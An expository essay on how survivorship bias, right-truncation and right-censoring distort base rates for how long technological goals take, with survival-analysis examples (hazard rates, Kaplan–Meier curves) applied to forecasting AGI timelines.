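# Survivorship bias and right-censoring in base rates of technological achievement

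## Base rates for how long a technology takes

Forecasters can estimate how long a new technology will take by collecting past technical goals, noting when people set and reached each one, and using the typical wait as a first guess. Two problems with this method are survivorship bias and right-censoring. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that are visible only because they succeeded, and it occurs here when the collection leaves out goals nobody reached. Right-censoring occurs when the collection includes goals that are still unmet, since forecasters know only that the wait for each is longer than the time since it was set.

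Forecasters have applied the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

### Why look at other technologies

The more obvious way to forecast AGI is to study AI, by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it, or how far today's best systems fall short. Forecasters call this the inside view, a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Every step needs a hard judgement about a system that nobody has built, and Davidson warns in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, that a forecaster may turn out to be wrong about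 what the steps were. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that inside-view models may share the same errors. If so, agreement between several of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Taking the outside view means setting aside the details of AI and looking at how similar efforts have gone. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only once a year how many researchers and how much computation the field uses, and that AGI does not exist yet. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by some later year. Holden Karnofsky poses nearly the same question in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes about AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution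 did. He concludes that an early arrival should not surprise anyone too much, because the history of AI is short and investment in it is growing fast.

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to help predict it. The *base rate* is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred in that class. A *prior* is the probability the forecaster assigns to the outcome before considering evidence specific to the new case. In Davidson's hypothetical example, researchers solve about 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years of starting on them. The hard problems are the reference class, and 25% in 20 years is the base rate. A forecaster who regards AGI as another such problem, and knows nothing else about it, starts with a prior of 25% that researchers will achieve it within the first 20 years of work.

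The base rate is a starting point, which the forecaster is then supposed to adjust up or down using inside-view evidence. Davidson acknowledges that the prior ignores how capable current AI systems are and how quickly they are improving, which some people would call the most important evidence. A base rate also leaves out the shift towards earlier AGI dates that Sarma and colleagues found in expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power.

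Sarma and colleagues doubt that base rates are a good starting point for forecasting AGI, since it has no precedent and historical analogies are therefore of limited value. AGI also belongs to many reference classes at once. It is a goal that an established scientific field is openly trying to reach. It would also transform work and society, and Davidson counts only two good examples of a development on that scale in some ten thousand years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. That gives a naive rate of one every five thousand years, which he raises considerably to allow for faster technical progress today. Davidson's reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold.

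Somebody who already has an opinion about AGI can probably find a class to match it. To address this, Davidson uses several classes, some pointing to high probabilities and some to low ones, and treats each result as only suggestive. This is reasonable, but forecasters must still use judgement to choose and weight the classes, because better statistics can only correct how they count the cases within a class. Kahneman and Tversky (2013), in *Intuitive prediction*, a chapter much older than its online publication date, observed that opinion and intuition play an important part in forecasts even when a mathematical model produces them.

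### What one record contains

A history of this kind has one record per goal. Each record needs a statement of the goal, a start date, an end date if there is one, and the goal's status at the last check. The *duration* runs from the start date to the end date or, if the goal is unmet, to the date of the last check.

Drug development has records like this, and they show why the status column matters. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) uses Cortellis, a database that follows each drug through the stages of development for each disease it might treat. A drug can pass a stage, fail it, or still be in it when the data end on 30 August 2019. Cortellis labels a project "No Development Reported" if it shows no activity for more than a year but no company has formally ended it. The median time to a success was 11.8 months, and the median time to a failure was 22.2 months. For projects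 that were still running or had no development reported, the median time without a result was 34.6 months. Part of that last figure is due to Cortellis's delay in recording inactivity. Even so, an analyst who kept only the successes would conclude that a stage takes about a year.

Large technological goals rarely leave such tidy paperwork, but four fates cover most of them.

| Fate | Example | State of the goal |
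|---|---|---|
| Achieved | Powered flight | The Wright brothers flew an aeroplane with an engine in 1903. |
| Still pursued | Fusion power | Physicists have worked on it since about 1950, and no power station runs on it yet. |
| Abandoned | Cold fusion | Most laboratories gave it up after failing to repeat a claim of 1989. |
| Impossible | Perpetual motion | A machine that does work forever without a source of energy would violate the conservation of energy. |

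Only powered flight has the kind of end date a forecaster wants. The other rows give a status as of a particular day, and in 1900 powered flight would have been in the second row. The last two fates are also harder to tell apart than they appear in the table, because people give up on goals for many reasons, including lack of money, and seldom prove that the goal was impossible.

The start and end dates are also a matter of choice. Powered flight took 104 years if it starts with George Cayley's fixed-wing design of 1799, but only about a dozen if it starts with Otto Lilienthal's gliders of the early 1890s. A supplement to Davidson's study, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, starts around 1900, before anyone had achieved sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine, and ends in 1969 with a man on the moon and a jumbo jet that could carry 366 passengers. That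 is 69 years, but few people in 1900 would have described the goal in those terms.

The same list includes the periodic table, which took 82 years from Lavoisier's definition of an element in 1789 to Mendeleev's table in 1871, and the steam engine, which is timed from the first commercial model in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of power in the United States. The periodic table's duration measures the time to a discovery, but the steam engine's measures how long a working machine took to spread. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability's first existence, its deployment, and its effects on society. They cite research on American factories in which the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Durations that measure spread are therefore unsuitable for forecasting when AGI will first exist. An average over both kinds of record has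 no clear meaning as an estimate of either time to invention or time to spread.

### Survival, hazard and the median

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, provides the tools for summarising these records. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live, and economists have applied it to labour disputes. In *Determinants of Patent Survival in Emerging Economies* (2022), a patent "dies" when it lapses because its owner stopped paying the renewal fee. The vocabulary sounds reversed for technological goals, because a goal "survives" for as long as people fail to reach it.

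Write T for the duration of a goal and F(t) for the share of goals that people have reached within t years. The *survival function* is the rest, the share still unmet after t years:

S(t) = 1 − F(t)

It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level. The *median duration* is the time at which it reaches one half.

The *hazard* is the chance per year that somebody achieves a goal which is still unmet. For yearly data,

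h(t) = (S(t − 1) − S(t)) / S(t − 1)

that is, the share of goals reached during year t, divided by the share still open when the year began. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019) has a concrete case. It deals with firms that sold equipment to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the hazard is the chance that a firm applies for a patent in a given year if it has never applied before. Firms that already have an application drop out of the count. The divisor therefore shrinks over time. If people reach five of 100 goals in the first year and five more in the second, the hazard is 5% at first and then 5/95, or about 5.3%.

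The simplest assumption is a hazard that never changes. Let it be 1% a year. Then 99% of the open goals remain open after each year, so

S(t) = 0.99^t

After 10 years, about 90% of the goals are still unmet. A quarter have been met by year 29 and half by year 69, so the median duration is 69 years. The mean is longer, at 100 years (one divided by the hazard, 1/0.01), because a long tail of slow cases raises the mean but hardly affects the median. About 13% of goals are still unmet after 200 years, and 5% after 300.

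Confusing the mean with the median changes a forecast. Suppose a historian reports that goals of some kind take 100 years "on average". A reader who takes this for a median will calculate a hazard of about 0.7% a year instead of 1%, and a 6.7% chance of success in the next ten years instead of 9.6%.

Under a constant hazard, the chance of success also doesn't depend on how long a goal has been open. A goal that has been open for 70 years has the same 1% chance next year as a goal set last week, and on average it still has 100 years to go. This is hard to believe for most real projects. When several steps must happen in sequence, as in one of the models Davidson tested, the yearly chance is very low at first, climbs to a peak and then slowly declines. In the drug study, the hazards change with how long a project has been in a stage. A constant hazard is still a useful reference point, as long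 as readers treat it as an assumption rather than a finding.

### Whether, and how long

Forecasters usually want a single number, such as the probability of AGI within 50 years. That number depends both on whether people ever reach a goal of this kind and on how long it takes them if they do.

The milestones in *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* took 78 years on average. Because the list includes only achievements, this average measures how long a goal took given that people reached it, not how likely they were to reach it. The average would be the same if every other goal of that period had failed, so it doesn't imply that AGI should take about 78 years.

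Suppose there are 100 achievable goals, each with a constant hazard of 1% a year. After a century, people will have met about 63 of them. Now suppose there is a second set of 100, in which 50 are impossible and the other 50 have the same 1% hazard. After a century, people will have met about 32. Whenever a historian collects the successes, the two sets will show the same pattern of durations, apart from chance, so the historian can't tell from the durations that half of the second set was impossible.

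The survival functions do differ. S(t) falls towards zero for the first set but levels off just above one half for the second, which therefore has no median duration and no finite mean. The second set's overall hazard starts at 0.5% a year and falls to about 0.33% by year 69, because the reachable goals are achieved and drop out of the pool while the impossible ones remain. The historian can see these differences only if the list includes the unmet goals and their ages.

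For AGI, there is some separate evidence on whether people can achieve it. The supplement to Davidson's study treats the human brain as proof that a generally intelligent system can exist, and notes that most experts think AGI is feasible. It also acknowledges that general intelligence might have to be biological, which the brain's existence does not rule out. None of this shows how long AGI will take, since the brain would be the same evidence whether AGI were ten years away or a thousand.

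### AGI as an unfinished duration

AGI is an awkward case to record. People usually date its start to 1956, the year of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that most regard as the beginning of the field of AI. The organisers' proposal rested on the conjecture that one could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Davidson takes this as a sign that AGI was a central aim from the outset.

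Other start dates are defensible, and Davidson tries several. One is 1945, the date of the first digital computer. Another is about 2000, when computing power comparable with the brain's first became affordable, so one can argue that earlier attempts hardly counted. A third is about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. In 2026 the goal is 70 years old counting from Dartmouth in 1956, but 26 from the latest of these dates and about 376 from the earliest. The choice should depend on when failed attempts became evidence of how difficult the task is. The 1956 date seems a fair compromise by that test, since hardly anyone was making a sustained attempt before then.

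AGI has no end date yet, and when it gets one will depend on the definition. Sarma and colleagues review several definitions. OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a lower bar than Davidson's "virtually any cognitive task", while others require a system to match the best human professionals. The wording can also change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

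AGI has not been achieved by Davidson's definition, and Sarma and colleagues (2026) also treat it as still to come. It is therefore recorded as a goal posed in 1956 and still pursued, with no end date and a duration of more than 70 years. That duration is not remarkable by itself, since with a constant hazard of 1% a year, about 49% of goals would still be open after 70 years.

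## Lists made only of successes

A list of technological achievements excludes goals that people are still pursuing, such as AGI, and goals they have given up. The milestones in the supplement to Davidson's study are such a list, as is any collection of famous mathematical problems that includes only solved ones. These lists are easy to compile because an achievement usually has a date and a book about it, but their durations are a poor guide to how long goals take in general.

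### Truncation and censoring

A list has survivorship bias if a goal's chance of appearing on it depends on whether people reached the goal. The average of the listed durations then estimates E(T | listed), the mean duration for listed goals, but a forecaster needs to know about all the goals that people set.

*Right truncation* is one specific way for this to happen. A case enters the data only if it finished before the date of observation. If people set a goal a years ago, it appears on today's list only if

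T ≤ a

On a 2026 list of achieved goals, a goal set in 1926 may have taken up to 100 years to achieve, but one set in 2006 can have taken no more than 20.

Right-censoring is a less serious problem than truncation, because a right-censored record still includes unfinished goals such as AGI. A truncated list omits them without marking the gap, so a reader can't tell how many are missing.

The difference carries over into the calculations. Let f(t) be the density of durations, which for yearly data is the share of all goals that people reach in year t. When statisticians fit a model to censored data, a goal met after t years contributes f(t), and a goal still open after a years contributes S(a), the probability of staying open that long. With truncated data they have only the goals that people met, and each contributes

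f(t) / F(a)

which is the probability that a goal takes t years, given that it takes no more than a. The open goals contribute nothing. A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because every addition has passed through the same filter.

### How much shorter the durations look

Suppose that people have set goals at a constant rate for the last W years, and that a historian lists every one they have reached so far. A goal that takes t years is on the list only if people set it at least t years ago. Of the W years in which they could have set it, W − t are early enough, which is a share of 1 − t/W. The listed durations therefore have a density proportional to

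f(t)(1 − t/W), for t between 0 and W

With W = 150, the list contains 90% of the goals that take 15 years, half of those that take 75, a fifth of those that take 120, and none that take more than 150.

Now let the hazard be constant, with a true mean duration of m years. The share of goals that people have met by today is

1 − (m/W)(1 − e^(−W/m))

If goals are set at a steady rate over 150 years, and the time needed to achieve each one is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 years, about 48% are achieved by the end of the period. The mean duration of those successes is about 39 years, compared with 100 for all the goals, and the median is 31 years, compared with 69.

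A forecaster who mistook 39 years for the true mean would calculate a hazard of about 2.6% a year and a 23% chance of success in the next ten years. The correct figures are 1% and just under 10%. AGI would also look unusually slow, because only 17% of the goals on the list take longer than 70 years, compared with half of all the goals in this example.

Reaching further back into history helps, though slowly.

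| Years the list covers (W) | Share of goals met by today | Mean duration on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 15 years |
| 150 | 48% | 39 years |
| 300 | 68% | 61 years |
| 1,000 | 90% | 89 years |

These figures assume that people set goals at a steady rate. If they have set more in recent decades, which seems likely, a larger share of goals is young and the shortfall is larger.

Truncation can also make progress seem to speed up when it hasn't. In the same example, the hazard is constant, yet the successes among goals set 150 years ago took 57 years on average, and the successes among goals set 30 years ago took 14. The recent average is lower because goals set 30 years ago that will take longer than 30 years to reach aren't on the list yet. A historian who sorted the list by start date would wrongly conclude that people now reach their goals four times as fast. Technology may really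 have sped up, but a list of successes would show shorter times for recent goals even if it hadn't.

### Failures and fame

Leaving slow successes off a list makes durations look too short, and leaving off failures makes success look more probable than it was. Omitting abandoned goals can also make durations look shorter, since many of those goals would presumably have taken a long time to reach if people had kept working on them.

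People can also forget the early failures within a success story. *Timing Technology*, an essay on start-up companies and the predictions of the MIT Media Lab, blames survivorship bias for the belief that successful companies were sure to succeed. It argues that each one had many lesser-known predecessors that tried the same thing. One of its examples is virtual reality, which engineers foresaw in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough. Anyone who remembers only the headsets of the 2010s will date its start decades too late and underestimate how long it took.

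Fame biases lists in the opposite direction, toward goals that took a long time. Some goals are famous because people failed to achieve them for so long, and someone writing a list from memory will think of powered flight before a routine improvement that took a team of engineers three years. Medical studies that recruit patients who are already ill have a similar bias. They include a larger share of long illnesses than of short ones, because a patient with a long illness can be recruited on more days. For a stable disease, according to Sun, Qin and Huang, the chance of sampling a given survival time is proportional to its length.

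One could object that fame cancels out truncation, so that the average on a list of famous successes is about right after all. It is possible to test this with the example above. Let a goal's chance of being remembered be proportional to its duration, as in the medical case. The density on the list is then proportional to

t f(t)(1 − t/W)

and with W = 150 the mean rises from 39 years to 64, which is still well short of 100. To bring it up to 100, the chance of being remembered would have to grow with roughly the fourth power of the duration. A goal that took 100 years would then be 16 times as likely to appear as one that took 50. That is a very strong preference for slow goals.

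The objection is stronger for a list that reaches further back. If W is 300 years, proportional fame gives a mean of 108 years, which is nearly right, but if W is 1,000 years, it gives 175, which is much too long. Fame can therefore cancel truncation, or more than cancel it, but only by coincidence. A forecaster would have to know how quickly fame grows with duration before relying on this effect. Some goals that people reached quickly are also famous, such as the atomic bomb, which came only seven years after the discovery of fission in 1938. Even a perfect cancellation would correct only the average duration. The list would still omit the failures, so success would still look too probable.

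### What historians write about

Most forecasters take their cases from published history, so it matters which cases historians choose to study. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Pinch and Bijker criticised historians of technology for concentrating on successes. They repeated a claim that only nine articles in 25 volumes of *Technology and Culture*, a leading journal, dealt with failed innovations. They credited the count to a conference paper by the historian John Staudenmaier, which the journal published as *What SHOT Hath Wrought and What SHOT Hath Not* (1984; SHOT is the Society for the History of Technology).

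In *Technology's Storytellers*, Staudenmaier analysed nearly 300 of the journal's articles. Nine out of 300 would be 3%, but the true share is probably lower because the 25 volumes must have held more articles than he analysed. The count is only a rough measure, since an article about a success may also describe the rivals that failed.

Pinch and Bijker use Bakelite, a synthetic resin, to show what historians miss when they work backwards from success. Chemists hardly noticed Bakelite when its inventor, Leo Baekeland, published his process in 1909, and as late as 1924 a 228-page German book on resins gave it a single page. Its prospects got worse during the First World War and recovered only after 1918, when sellers dumped wartime stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients, which lowered the price. Yet many histories of plastics begin with Bakelite and attribute its later success to its excellent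 properties. Someone listing important inventions in 1915 could easily have left it out, and without the cheap phenol it might not be on such lists today.

Even these critics mostly chose successes for their own research. The project behind their paper studied aluminium, Bakelite, the fluorescent lamp, the safety bicycle, the Sulzer loom and the transistor, all of which went into commercial use.

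The historian David Edgerton complains more broadly, in *De la innovación al uso* (2002), that his colleagues treat the history of technology as the history of innovation, and so neglect the older technologies that most people use. He doesn't think they study innovation properly either. Few innovations ever come into wide use, and he remarks in a note that a real history of innovation would presumably deal mostly with failures. He writes in *Creole technologies and global histories* that the usual histories cover "the early history of some technologies which later became important", rather than the technologies people had or the ones they invented. This is very close to a definition of right truncation, because a technology enters the record only if it later becomes important.

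Historians have long known about the problem. In 1959, Howard Mumford Jones called for more research on failed innovations, as Bauer recounts in *Failed innovations* (2013). Others repeated the call, but it was the late 1980s before a few scholars acted on it. Gooday, in *Re-writing the "book of blots"*, sees interest in failure as now prominent in the field, whereas Coopersmith, in *The Elephant in the Room*, finds that historians still concentrate on success.

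Applying this evidence to base rates requires caution because historians use the word "failure" loosely. Coopersmith uses it for technologies that didn't work, but also for late delivery, poor economics and the collapse of a company promoting something new. A machine that worked but didn't sell is a commercial failure, yet a forecaster who wants to know when people first reached a technical goal would count it as a success. Nine articles in 25 volumes therefore can't be used to estimate how many technical goals are missing from history books, though they make it hard to believe that the books contain a fair sample. More case studies of failure wouldn't be enough to fix that, because a forecaster needs to know the total number of goals people set, including those that interested no historian.

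### An informal list

Adding a few unmet goals to a list of technologies doesn't make it a representative sample. One example is an amateur survey of technology timelines, posted on an online forum in about 2020. Its compiler, who hoped to become a little less confused about how AI might develop, admitted that he had no particular method for choosing the technologies. He sorted them into groups only afterwards.

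| Group | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Established | Weather forecasting, nuclear weapons, cryptocurrency, mobile phones, text recognition, speech recognition, machine translation, contact lenses |
| In progress | Virtual reality, text generation, solar sails, self-driving cars, space tourism, prediction systems |
| Not yet achieved | Flying cars, teleportation, space colonisation, automated data analysis |

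The survey is better than a list of successes because ten of its 18 technologies were still unfinished or out of reach. But its success rate of 8 out of 18, or 44%, doesn't measure how often people achieve their goals. The compiler took the out-of-reach technologies from ideas in science fiction and could have added many more, so the rate depends on when he stopped looking. The survey's count of countries that tried to build nuclear weapons is more useful because it includes the countries that failed.

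The start dates are also inconsistent. The compiler dates contact lenses from 1888, when an eye doctor fitted the first glass ones, but dates space colonisation from an 1869 story about an inhabited artificial satellite. Leonardo da Vinci had speculated about contact lenses in 1508, and counting from then would make their history 380 years longer. This mistake is easy to make because a success can be dated from its first working version, while an unmet goal often has only a first mention. The inconsistency makes successes seem to have taken less time than they did, compared with unmet goals.

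The end dates are no easier to set. The compiler couldn't find a moment when weather forecasts or contact lenses "became good", because both improved gradually over a century or more. Forecasters have to decide how to set dates before they look at the cases, because otherwise they can unintentionally choose dates that fit the answer they expect.

### Analysing truncated records

Researchers can sometimes learn from a truncated list if the start dates are reliable. Statisticians worked out how to do this during the early years of AIDS, when they needed to know the incubation period, the time from infection with HIV to the development of AIDS. Patients infected by blood transfusion were especially informative because the date of the transfusion gave the date of infection. But as Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola explain in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to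 AIDS* (1988), nobody knew how many people had been infected this way, and the data contained only those who had already developed AIDS. In one set of these records, the infections go back to April 1978 and the reports stop in mid-1986, so a patient infected in January 1984 could be included only if AIDS developed within two and a half years.

Lagakos and colleagues dealt with this by analysing the process in reverse time, working backwards from the longest durations to the shortest instead of starting at infection and waiting for AIDS. John Kalbfleisch and Jerald Lawless published their own analysis of transfusion cases a year later, in 1989.

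A small example shows why working backwards helps. Suppose a list contains 80 technological goals that were achieved. Fifty were set 100 years ago, and of these, 30 took less than 50 years and 20 took longer. The other 30 were set 50 years ago, so all of them took less than 50 years. In total, 60 of the 80 successes, or 75%, took less than 50 years.

That figure is too high, because only the older goals have had a chance to be slow. The method therefore starts with the slow successes and compares them only with successes from goals that are old enough. Twenty of those 50 took between 50 and 100 years, so the remaining 60% took less than 50. In symbols,

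F(50) / F(100) = 1 − 20/50 = 0.6

With real data, statisticians repeat this step for every duration on the list, from the longest down, and multiply the results. The answer also suggests that the younger group will produce about 20 more successes over the next 50 years.

The calculation assumes that newer goals take about as long as older ones and that, among goals of the same age, slow successes are no more likely to appear on the list than fast ones. Selection by fame violates the second assumption. The calculation also requires accurate start dates, which can be hard to establish. For example, people disagree by decades about when work on powered flight began.

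Even if all this holds, the method gives only the ratio F(50)/F(100), not F(100) itself, the share of goals that people reach within a century. The 50 older successes could have come from 60 goals or from 6,000, and the ratio would be 0.6 in both cases. The transfusion records had the same limitation. They covered a little over eight years, and the typical incubation period for untreated adults turned out to be about ten, so most of the distribution lay outside the data.

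To go further, an analyst has to assume a shape for the missing part, such as a constant hazard. The resulting estimate is very weak. The next table shows the earlier example, with goals set at a steady rate over 150 years, for different true mean durations.

| True mean duration | Goals met by today, out of 100 | Mean duration on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 68 | 30 years |
| 100 years | 48 | 39 years |
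| 200 years | 30 | 44 years |
| 1,000 years | 7 | 49 years |

A list of successes looks much the same whether the goals take 100 years on average or 1,000. If the hazard is constant, the expected mean time on the list never exceeds 50 years, a third of the period covered, however low the hazard is. With 20 successes, chance typically moves the observed mean by about seven years in either direction, so an observed mean of 44 years would be compatible with any true mean from 100 years to 1,000 or more.

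The number of goals people set would be far more informative. The true mean is around 100 years if the 20 successes came from about 40 goals, but around 1,000 if they came from 280.

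## How to count goals that are still unmet

A forecaster with a complete list of met and unmet goals still has to decide how to record the durations of the unmet ones. Excluding them would leave only successes, while entering 80 years for a goal that has been open for 80 years would treat it as achieved today.

An invented list of ten goals shows how the calculation works. People achieved five of them, after 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90 years. The other five are still unmet after 30, 60, 80, 100 and 120 years. For the achieved goals alone, the mean time to success was 53 years and the median was 50.

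### What an unmet goal contributes

The calculation uses two numbers for each goal: t, the number of years observed, and d, which is 1 if people have achieved the goal and 0 if they haven't. On the invented list, the first success is (20, 1) and the youngest unmet goal is (30, 0).

To fit a model, statisticians calculate its likelihood, which is the probability of getting these records if the model is true, and look for the hazard that makes the likelihood as large as possible. An achieved goal contributes f(t), as before, and an unmet one contributes S(t). For a goal still unmet after 80 years, this means adding up everything that could still happen. People might achieve it in year 81, in year 82 or in any later year, or they might never achieve it. Together these possibilities make up the share of goals that stay open for more than 80 years:

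f(81) + f(82) + … + (share never achieved) = S(80)

The two contributions have a common factor. People can achieve a goal at age t only if it was still open until then, so in continuous time, which keeps the algebra short,

f(t) = h(t) S(t)

Every goal contributes S(t), and each achievement also brings in a factor of h(t). The likelihood of the whole list is the product, over all the goals, of

h(t)^d S(t)

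### Achievements divided by exposure

Now let the hazard be constant, so that S(t) = e^(−ht). If k is the number of achievements and X is the *exposure*, the total years for which all the goals were open, the product simplifies to

L = h^k e^(−hX)

Its logarithm is k log h − hX, which has a slope of k/h − X. The slope is zero, and the likelihood greatest, when

h = k / X

The best estimate of the hazard is the number of achievements divided by the exposure, which is the total time all the goals have been open. On the invented list, the five achieved goals were open for a total of 265 years and the five unmet ones have been open for 390, so the hazard is 5/655, or about 0.76% a year. That implies a mean duration of 131 years and a median of 91, compared with 53 and 50 for the successes alone. These ten records are about 17 times as probable if the true mean is 131 years as they are if it is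 53.

Rocke (2024), in *Basic Quantities and Models*, inverts the formula to estimate the mean as the sum of all the times, finished and unfinished, divided by the number of finished ones. An unmet goal therefore raises the estimate a little every year. If another year passes with none of the five open goals met, the exposure grows to 660 years and the estimated mean to 132 years.

Counting unmet goals improves the estimate of the mean but does little to make it more precise. The standard error of the hazard is the square root of k divided by X, which for this list is 0.34 percentage points, or 45% of the estimate. That percentage depends only on the number of achievements, so it would stay at 45% if the list had ten more unmet goals, each 60 years old, even though the estimated mean would rise to 251 years. Rodríguez notes in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function* that the likelihood has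 the same form as if the number of achievements were a Poisson count, the usual model for rare events. On that basis, a 95% range for the true mean of the invented list is about 56 to 400 years. The mean of the successes, 53 years, is just below that range.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Total exposure is the same for one goal watched for 100 years as for 100 goals watched for one year each. Treating the two as equivalent is misleading unless the hazard is constant as goals age. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, from Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), is the usual way to avoid assuming a constant hazard. According to Stalpers and Kaplan (2018), in *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, Kaplan was interested in how long vacuum tubes lasted in undersea telephone cables, while Meier came to the problem through a paper on cancer. They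 submitted separate manuscripts, and the journal recommended that they combine them.

The estimator splits a long wait into shorter intervals. To stay open for 50 years, a goal must stay open for 20 years, then from year 20 to year 35, then from year 35 to year 50. A forecaster estimates the probability that a goal stays open through each interval, using the goals still under observation at that age, and multiplies the probabilities.

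On the invented list, all ten goals were still unmet just before year 20, when people achieved one, so the curve falls to 9/10, or 0.90. The 30-year-old unmet goal then drops out of the count because nobody has seen what happens to it after year 30. This doesn't lower the curve, but it leaves eight goals under observation just before year 35, when people achieved another. The curve then falls to 0.90 × 7/8, or about 0.79. The remaining steps work the same way.

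| Years since people set the goal | Goals under observation just before | Share still open just after | Estimate of S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 35 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.68 |
| 70 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.54 |
| 90 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.36 |

The curve passes one half at year 90, so the median is 90 years. The exposure method gave 91, though with ten goals such close agreement is partly luck.

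The curve stays at 0.36 from year 90 to year 120, the age of the oldest goal, where it ends. Kaplan and Meier say only that the true value after that lies between zero and the last estimate. In their example, half the items in a sample fail within a day and the other half still work after 1,000 days. This is enough to report that 50% last 1,000 days, but not that they last forever. For the same reason, 0.36 isn't an estimate of the share of goals that people will never achieve. The constant-hazard model does give estimates for later years, such as 22% still unmet after 200 years, but these depend entirely on the assumption that the hazard stays the same.

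The curve stops before it reaches zero, so it doesn't give a mean duration either. But the area under the curve up to 120 years is the average time a goal stays open during its first 120 years, which is about 80 years.

The last part of the curve also depends on very few goals. Only three were under observation just before year 90, and a single achievement took the estimate from 0.54 to 0.36. If that goal were still unmet today, the curve would never reach one half and there would be no median. Kaplan and Meier's formula for sampling error gives a standard error of about 0.19 at year 90, twice what it is at year 20. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests cutting off the graph where fewer than five patients remain under observation. On the invented list that happens after year 70, when the estimate is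 still 0.54, so a forecaster who followed the rule could say only that the median is more than 70 years. Real lists have the same problem. The curve in Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* has few data points in its last hundred years.

### Two opposite mistakes

People who don't use these methods tend to drop unmet goals or count them as permanent failures. Stalpers and Kaplan trace the warning against both mistakes to the statistician Major Greenwood, who wrote in 1926 about patients still alive when a study ended. Removing those with short follow-up makes survival look too low, and assuming they all live to the end of the study makes it look too high. A living patient corresponds to an unmet goal, so dropping unmet goals makes achievement look too fast, and counting them as failures makes it look too rare.

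The invented list gives these estimates of the share of goals that people achieve.

| Method | Within 50 years | Within 80 years | Within 120 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the unmet goals | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 32% | 46% | 64% |
| Constant hazard (5/655) | 32% | 46% | 60% |
| Count the unmet goals as failures | 30% | 40% | 50% |

In this sample, dropping unmet goals distorts the estimate more than counting them as failures does, especially in the early years. Counting them as failures causes little error at 50 years, because only one of the five unmet goals is less than 50 years old. The error grows at longer horizons, because the estimate can never exceed 50%, however long people keep trying.

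How much it matters to drop unfinished cases depends on how many there are and when observation of them ended. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 patients, with about 31% of the times censored. The true median was 25 years. Dropping the censored cases gave a median of 22, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 25.1. Kaplan and Meier give a more extreme example, in which 100 items are tested for two years and another 1,000 for only one. Fifteen of the first group last the full two years, and 250 of the second are still working after one. If the analyst drops those 250, 15 of the remaining 850 items, or 1.8%, appear to last two years. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 12.7%.

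Surgery offers an example of the opposite mistake. In 1894 William Halsted reported on the first 50 women to have his operation for breast cancer. Nineteen had died, which makes a survival rate of 62%, but he had operated on some of the women only recently. When Stalpers and Kaplan applied the Kaplan–Meier method to his records, they found that only 41% survived for more than three years. Someone who looks at a list of recent technological goals and concludes that most of them failed is also treating early results as final, as Halsted's readers did with the 62%.

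### When being unfinished is informative

All of this assumes that knowing a goal is unfinished today gives no information about its prospects beyond what its age gives. On the invented list, the 30-year-old unmet goal must have the same chances from now on as the older goals had when they were 30.

Kaplan and Meier write that the assumption "deserves careful scrutiny", and one of their examples applies to technology. If surgeons adopt a better technique five years before a study ends, it helps only the recent patients, who also have the shortest follow-up. The older patients' later years then poorly predict how the recent patients will fare. A historian who follows every goal up to 2026 has a similar problem, because the age of an unmet goal depends only on when people set it. The assumption is then that goals from different periods are equally hard. If research has become faster, the estimates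 will be too pessimistic about young goals. If people reached the easy goals first and have since set harder ones, the estimates will be too optimistic. The assumption can also fail when people abandon a goal because it looks hopeless.

The records alone can't show whether the assumption holds. Kaplan and Meier explain that if an analyst has only the observed times and the status of each case, the data will always fit a model in which the assumption holds, and also many in which it fails. In the invented list, the mean duration would be about 66 years if people achieved all five open goals tomorrow, but there would be no finite mean if they never achieved any of them. Both outcomes are consistent with the ten records. The forecaster gets an estimate of 131 years only by assuming that the open goals will follow the same pattern as the others.

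Start dates allow a partial check. Kaplan and Meier suggest grouping the cases by how long the analyst could have observed them, estimating a separate curve for each group and comparing the curves. For example, an analyst could compare goals set before 1900 with those set later. This requires many achievements in each group, so ten goals are far too few.

### Goals that join the list late

So far the calculation has counted each goal from the year people set it. That is correct only if the list would have included the goal no matter how soon people achieved it, which isn't true of many lists. Suppose a magazine published a list of unsolved problems in 1980, and one of them dated from 1920. If somebody had solved it in 1950, the magazine wouldn't have listed it. Because the list could include the problem only if it was still unsolved in 1980, its first 60 years must not count as exposure.

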